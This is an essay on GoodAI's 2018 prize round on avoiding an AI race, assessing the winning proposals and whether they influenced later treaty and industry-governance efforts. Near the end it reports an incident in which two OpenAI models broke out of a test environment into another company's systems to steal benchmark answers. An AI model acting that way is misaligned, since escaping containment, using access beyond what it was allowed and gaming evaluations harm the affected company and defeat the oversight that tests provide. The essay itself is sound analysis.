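Level 3 is too broad. One method the article considers for stopping AI is setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy the world's unshielded electronics, which could cause mass starvation. The authors call such methods impractical and morally unacceptable, yet the result would count as level 3 for as long as nobody could build AI. They also accept a world without AI as an outcome but reject "no AI" as a solution, partly because people would miss out on AI's benefits. That objection applies to the outcome as much as to the method, since people would miss out however that world came about.

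The ranking also cannot settle the most important choice a government might face in a race, between a safe level 3 and a gamble that could end at level 5 or in extinction. To compare the two, the government would need to know how likely each result is and how much better level 5 is than level 3, but the article estimates neither.

### Does the scheme help anyone choose?

It helps a little, mostly by distinguishing between local and global safety. Anyone with a plan for making one AI safe can ask how the plan would apply to an AI built by someone else, and many plans don't cover this. It would have been a good question for the other entrants.

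The four classes are less useful. Three of them count AIs (none, one or many), but the fourth is about whether humans are part of the system, and an upload could be one AI or one of millions. The classes also overlap. Turchin and colleagues discuss AI spread through the whole economy, like a market, under "one AI", and later compare it to an almost infinite number of AIs. They put a network of AI police under both "one AI" and "many AIs". More importantly, nobody can simply choose the number of AIs. Turchin and colleagues themselves say it depends on how many teams there are and how fast AI improves itself, and that a slow takeoff leaves room for more AIs.

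The part on the race itself has a similar weakness. It lists fourteen kinds of action that might make a race safer, but three of them are changing the number of participants, changing the total funding and "increasing or decreasing" openness. A government could not tell from the list whether to raise or lower each one. The paper acknowledges that even well-meant measures could have unpredictable effects. It does make one useful observation, that a single actor can speed up research but slowing it down takes global cooperation.

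When the authors come to choose, they do so mostly by elimination. A ban would be unethical and ineffective, the world lacks the coordination for an AI Nanny and the technology for uploads, and nobody will be able to control a self-improving AI for a couple of decades. They expect a mild form of superintelligence to come from companies such as Google that use AI to improve their own organisations. They then name five local approaches that might spread safely:

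- "Comprehensive AI Services", Eric Drexler's idea of superintelligence as a collection of narrow tools with no goals of their own
- research on uploads or models of human minds
- organisations in which people and AI work together
- "robotic mind-bricks", which are cheap, limited AIs with safety measures built in
- AI safety sold as a service, much like antivirus software

The paper lists uploads although it has already said that the technology for them is missing. According to the paper, the tools, the uploads and the mind-bricks would provide a basis for AI police. But police able to stop a rogue AI in any country would need much the same authority as the UN agency or the Nanny, both of which the paper dismissed as politically unachievable. Calling this a local solution does not settle who would grant that authority.

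Selling safety is the most promising of the five because it gives developers a reason to take part. They want an AI that does what it is told, and buying a proven method is cheaper than inventing one. Turchin and colleagues point out that the buyer could still give the AI a selfish goal, so selling safety doesn't address GoodAI's second worry, that a few people would keep the benefits. It also works only if the safety product makes the AI more useful. If the product slows the buyer down, as precautions do in Armstrong's model, a company in a close race will be tempted to go without it. Cheap, safe mind-bricks could remove the commercial reason to build other AIs, but not the military one, which Aldana expected to bring governments into the race.

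### From the entry to the article

An earlier version by Turchin and Denkenberger, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, has the same title as the prize entry and cites a web page retrieved in March 2018, two months before the round closed. It is probably the entry or close to it, though it does not mention the contest. This version already has the four classes and five levels, with "Lone wolf" in place of "Last man", but does not yet include Drexler's AI services or the discussion of which local solutions might spread safely.

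Turchin and Denkenberger ended the earlier version with two dangers to reduce: a rogue AI emerging inside a self-improving company, and a cold or hot war after countries build AI into their defences. Both are closer to the contest's subject than the list that replaced them. Turchin and Denkenberger had also planned to consider whether a local power or a global authority could carry out each solution. The article omits this, though it would have been a better guide to action than a count of AIs.

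Some of the later changes are corrections. The earlier version treats an AI built around a human mind as free of the alignment problem, while the article adds that the person's values might not match everyone else's. The article also omits an earlier estimate that Google could be one or two years ahead of its competitors.

### Three entries with little on record

The other three winning texts are not readily available. GoodAI linked to them as PDFs from its results page but published no summary of what they propose, so their mechanisms and the incentives they rely on can't be assessed. GoodAI's pages do describe the authors.

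Athimoolam, who won a top prize, was a freelancer working on AGI modelled on biology that allowed for emotions and creative thought. He believed that anyone trying to build AGI should start with neuroscience and that the deep learning of the time would not lead to AGI. Klimek, a runner-up, was a business consultant with a computer science degree from Charles University in Prague. Stuttard, Slabukho's co-author on *The AI Engineers' Guild*, wrote screenplays, novels and video games in Prague. According to GoodAI, his work in science fiction inspired him and a writing student to enter.

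GoodAI does not say what a member of the guild would have to promise or who would enforce it. Other people have since proposed ways to bind individual engineers, whereas Worley's SRO would bind companies. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes requiring AI engineers to hold licences and comply with industry standards. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online project proposal, explores a pledge by researchers to pause AI development under certain conditions.

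An engineer's promise still applies at their next job, so it could affect a company that refused to join an SRO, as long as that company needed engineers who had made the promise. But an engineer who refuses to work on something risks their career, and the employer may only need to find a replacement. That is a good reason to make a pledge conditional, for instance on enough colleagues signing it. A participant in the online discussion *Unions for AI safety?* warned that companies may stop hiring safety-minded staff if they come to think such staff slow them down. The most reckless companies would then have the least cautious engineers. A compulsory licence would prevent some of this, since no company could legally avoid licensed staff, but it would need government backing and would not apply abroad.

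Companies control the budgets, the computers and the decision to release a system, so an effective SRO could do more than a guild. But engineers are likely to know when their employer is racing in secret. If their reports helped an SRO catch 90 percent of secret racers instead of half, the penalty needed in Worley's first example would fall from over $4 trillion to just over $2.2 trillion.

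## What did GoodAI learn, and did the ideas reach later AI governance?

The judges concluded that none of the 59 entries was a "complete robust solution" to every pitfall of an AI race. Rosa announced this in July 2018 and described the round as a first stage, meant to collect as many different ideas as possible. The next round would probably set measurable targets (KPIs) and test proposals for robustness.

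The verdict isn't much of a criticism, since nobody could have expected an essay to solve every problem of a race. The plan to test robustness in the next round was more useful. The judging criteria did not cover errors of reasoning, such as Aldana's mislabelled Stag Hunt, and a robustness test could have caught them.

### The round that did not follow

That next round does not seem to have taken place. GoodAI's results page, still online in July 2026, lists only two rounds, which together paid out $22,000, or 0.44 percent of the announced $5 million. Rosa had also promised to continue the gradual-learning round in 2018, but the page lists no results for that either.

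GoodAI supported the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran with Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge. Entrants submitted AI agents to take tests that researchers use on animals, such as a test of whether an animal knows that a hidden object still exists. Entrants knew only the names and short descriptions of the ten test categories. They could practise on 300 problems but saw only their score in each category. GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) announced the winners that January from more than 60 entries.

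This was close to what Rosa had planned, with measurable targets and tests that entrants could not rehearse in detail, but it tested AI agents instead of policies, which are much harder to test. People could have tested each scheme by playing companies and states that try to cheat it. Participants at the Tokyo workshop had discussed simulation games as a way to understand a race, and one of them, Shahar Avin, was adding superintelligence to the strategy game *Civilization V*.

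GoodAI does not appear to have published a synthesis of the 59 entries either. Its public account consists of Rosa's announcement and the results pages, which describe the winners' careers more than their ideas. GoodAI had permission to publish every entry, but it encouraged entrants to post their own on its forum. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, how many entrants proposed a treaty or whether the judges passed over better entries than the ones they chose.

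GoodAI has since moved on to other work. It closed its game *AI People* to players in April 2025, and most of its later posts are about autonomous drones, though it still publishes occasional essays on AI and society. In *Prometheus*, GoodAI announced that it was turning the drone project into a separate company.

GoodAI still favored developing AI quickly after the contest. In an April 2023 interview with Forbes, Rosa argued that stopping OpenAI's development would be foolish. Rosa (2023) wrote in his blog biography that GoodAI's mission was to develop AGI "as fast as possible" to help humanity. The Tokyo report had used almost the same words in 2017 as an example of a good motive that could still produce a race. GoodAI's case for its drones also sounds like an argument for racing. GoodAI (2026) wrote that "this technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where".

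### The panel in Prague

Five of the prize winners went to Prague in August 2018 for the Human-Level AI conference, which GoodAI helped to organise. On 24 August they discussed their ideas on a panel with nine guests. Two of the guests, Yampolskiy and Dignum, had judged the round. The others included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations crime and justice research institute, and Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA. GoodAI promised videos of the session, but no record of what anyone said is readily available.

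Worley, who spoke on the panel, came away thinking that safety researchers lived in a bubble. Many of the AGI builders at the conference thought their work needed only the normal caution of any engineering discipline. Worley thought this was partly because they had not reflected enough and partly because it is hard to accept an idea that would interrupt one's life's work. This was one person's impression, based on dozens of conversations.

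One researcher asked Worley what to do with an idea that might push AI in a dangerous direction. Worley suggested contacting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and later proposed that either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute should become the standard place to take such ideas. A reader objected that mainstream AI researchers hardly knew either organisation. GoodAI's first workshop had proposed an "AI safety helpline" to meet much the same need.

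In an interview for *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018), Afanasjeva said that more than 40 percent of the conference attendees who answered a survey expected AGI within five to ten years, which would be between 2023 and 2028. According to Worley, nearly everyone there also agreed that deep learning, as it then existed, lacked some key ingredients. Most of the progress since then has come from deep learning, so the attendees may turn out to have been more accurate about the date than about the method.

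### The fifteen-year forecast

The Tokyo workshop of October 2017 also produced a forecast. Rosa and colleagues assumed that companies were then racing to improve narrow AI (AI for particular tasks) and competing mainly for talent. They expected that at some point, "possibly 15 years" away (2032, counting from the workshop), there would be a widely recognised race towards a "winner takes all" scenario, in which the prize would be an AGI that could improve itself.

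People recognised the race well before that. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by describing companies racing to develop and deploy AI, and its 908 individual signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that several US developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI also does some of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

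It is less clear that the winner will take all. The Tokyo group imagined a single actor with a monopoly on AGI, years ahead of everyone else, but the leaders' margins seem much smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is closer to another path the workshop described, in which many actors at a similar level advance step by step, as the Soviet Union and the United States did early in the space race. A six-month lead could still be decisive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats it as deeply uncertain whether any country could gain a lasting, decisive advantage this way.

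The race arrived at least six years earlier than the workshop guessed, and nobody knows yet how much the winner will get. But Rosa and colleagues also listed counter-assumptions to their forecast, including that the race would still be incremental after 15 years, so almost any outcome would have matched something on their list. They were more clearly right to assume that AGI would take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure. Their counter-assumption was that small groups might get there with a few key insights, but according to Scher and colleagues, frontier AI now takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

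### Who cites the entries?

Very few later works cite an entry, though such citations would be the best evidence of influence. Yampolskiy invited entrants to submit papers to a special issue of *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) collected its ten papers in the book *Artificial Superintelligence*. Prize winners wrote only one of them, the article by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had attended the Tokyo workshop, wrote another. Some of the remaining authors may have entered the contest and lost, but GoodAI's results pages list only the winners. The editors' preface does not mention the contest.

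One of the other nine papers, Meng-Leong How's study of how education officials could oversee AI tutoring software, cites Turchin and colleagues. The citation appears in a list of six papers on strategy and coordination, all from the same special issue. This shows that How knew what else was in the issue, but not that the classification of global solutions affected How's argument.

Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) mention the contest itself in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California. They write that the round did not provide a complete solution but was "a valuable contribution to understanding sub-issues, such as the AI weapons race". Their assessment is not independent, because Afanasjeva had directed the contest and Yampolskiy, a co-author, had judged it. The passage names no entries.

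GoodAI's workshops appear more in later work on AI governance than the prize entries do. Duettmann and colleagues link to GoodAI's roadmap of AGI races and reproduce its model of the actors' incentives, which came from the first workshop. *To regulate or not* (2019), a game-theory paper on the race for AI supremacy, lists the Tokyo report among its references.

One piece of advice may have spread the same way. Like Afanasjeva and colleagues after the first workshop, the Foresight white paper recommends early cooperation "on concrete issues with lower stakes" to set a precedent for later. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues quote that recommendation in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of Foresight's 2019 meeting, as a reason for Chinese and foreign AI developers to work together. But the white paper does not credit the advice to GoodAI, and negotiators in many fields begin with the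 easy issues, so the idea could well have come from someone else at the meeting.

There is even less evidence that the other winners' ideas reached later AI governance. Searches for the title of Aldana's paper turn up no work that cites it. A search of research preprints for the round's name finds no paper that cites a winning entry. The LessWrong post that linked to Rosa's announcement of the winners got 24 points and no comments.

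Later writers on AI treaties had plenty of more recent proposals to draw on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a 2023 scheme for developers to pause together and another from that year to certify whole jurisdictions. If the GoodAI entries had shaped the field, they would probably be easier to find in its literature, though a search can miss a citation in a work as long as *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas with more than 450 notes.

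### The people involved

Several people connected with the round worked on AI governance afterwards, but most of them had been doing so before it. Ó hÉigeartaigh already ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Yampolskiy had his own treaty proposal, written with Ramamoorthy. Duettmann and colleagues describe it as a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, possibly with a global task force to monitor research and enforce safety guidelines. It resembles Aldana's coordination regime at least as closely as any recent treaty draft does, so any later influence Yampolskiy had on thinking about treaties need not have come from the contest.

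Aldana's entry began at Yale. In the acknowledgements to *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), Aldana thanks Allan Dafoe, whose seminar on the global politics of AI introduced the subject. The paper also received an honourable mention for a Yale essay prize. Dafoe's students and colleagues could have spread similar ideas without hearing of GoodAI.

Aldana also thanks Maas and Jade Leung, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Maas, Leung and Yampolskiy all attended Foresight's 2018 meeting, so they may have discussed the round. But the acknowledgements show only that Maas and Leung helped Aldana, and there is no sign that Aldana's paper changed their views. Aldana's later career is hard to trace.

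GoodAI seems to have been present in these circles only briefly. Two people from GoodAI, Afanasjeva and Marek Havrda, attended the 2018 meeting. Nobody from GoodAI is on the 2019 participant list, and neither is Yampolskiy.

### The SRO and its look-alikes

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, looks something like Worley's SRO. It is an industry body that supports safety research and shares good practice, but it lacks the heavy penalties that Worley's argument depended on. The Partnership on AI, an earlier industry body that Worley had suggested could serve as the SRO, is a more obvious precedent.

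Worley had also borrowed the idea of an SRO from older professions and industries, and the Forum's founders could have done the same independently. One of Worley's models was the US Green Building Council. Maas's review includes the Council's certification scheme, Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design, among voluntary governance tools that have had mixed success.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, starts from the same problem as Worley. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it in a personal capacity, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less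 careful rivals. They want a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

Worley would have started without the government and brought it in later, whereas the signatories went to the government first. The statement can also be explained without Worley's entry. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Nolan reports that the incident seemed to cause widespread alarm in the laboratories. Turchin and colleagues had thought only a spectacular accident would get countries to support a ban. This incident was much smaller than the disasters they imagined, and the signatories asked for much less than a ban.

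The statement does suggest that the gap Worley saw in Prague has narrowed. In 2018 Worley met AGI builders who thought ordinary caution was enough. Eight years later, senior people building these systems publicly warned that AI might start designing its successors faster than anyone could understand or control.

### The coordination regime and the new treaty drafts

Governments have not yet agreed whether they need a regime like Aldana's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it an ongoing challenge to decide where international coordination is necessary and in what form. A 2026 essay by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, goes further and proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Under this plan, according to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything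 except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The plan is a little like the "open net" of Turchin and colleagues, but it relies on outside groups to check the companies' work, not on AIs to police each other.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted the closest match to Aldana's regime. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

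Aldana chose the same two states, but in Aldana's regime they build advanced AI and divide the benefits, while Scher's coalition prevents anyone from building superintelligence. If both states comply with Scher's ban, neither gains or loses anything from superintelligence, so R, the payoff from cooperating, is zero. In Aldana's formulas, a state that defects gains X, the net expected value of its own project, whatever its rival does. If X is negative, complying is the dominant strategy. If X is positive, the states face a Prisoner's Dilemma, or a Deadlock if X is also larger than the harm each expects from the other's project.

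Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. If a project has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise succeeds, X is negative for any state that considers catastrophe more than nine times as bad as success is good. Such a state would hold back without a treaty, so inspections matter mainly for states that are less worried. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and expect more countries to join as they understand the risks better. Aldana also wanted to change what states believe, but wrote much less about how to check whether they comply.

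In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues doubted that everyone developing AGI could be reliably monitored, because nobody knew what hardware it would take. Scher and colleagues can propose to locate and count chips because frontier AI turned out to need so many. Their plan therefore depends on a fact that none of the 2018 entrants could have known for certain, which makes it more likely that Scher and colleagues arrived at it independently.
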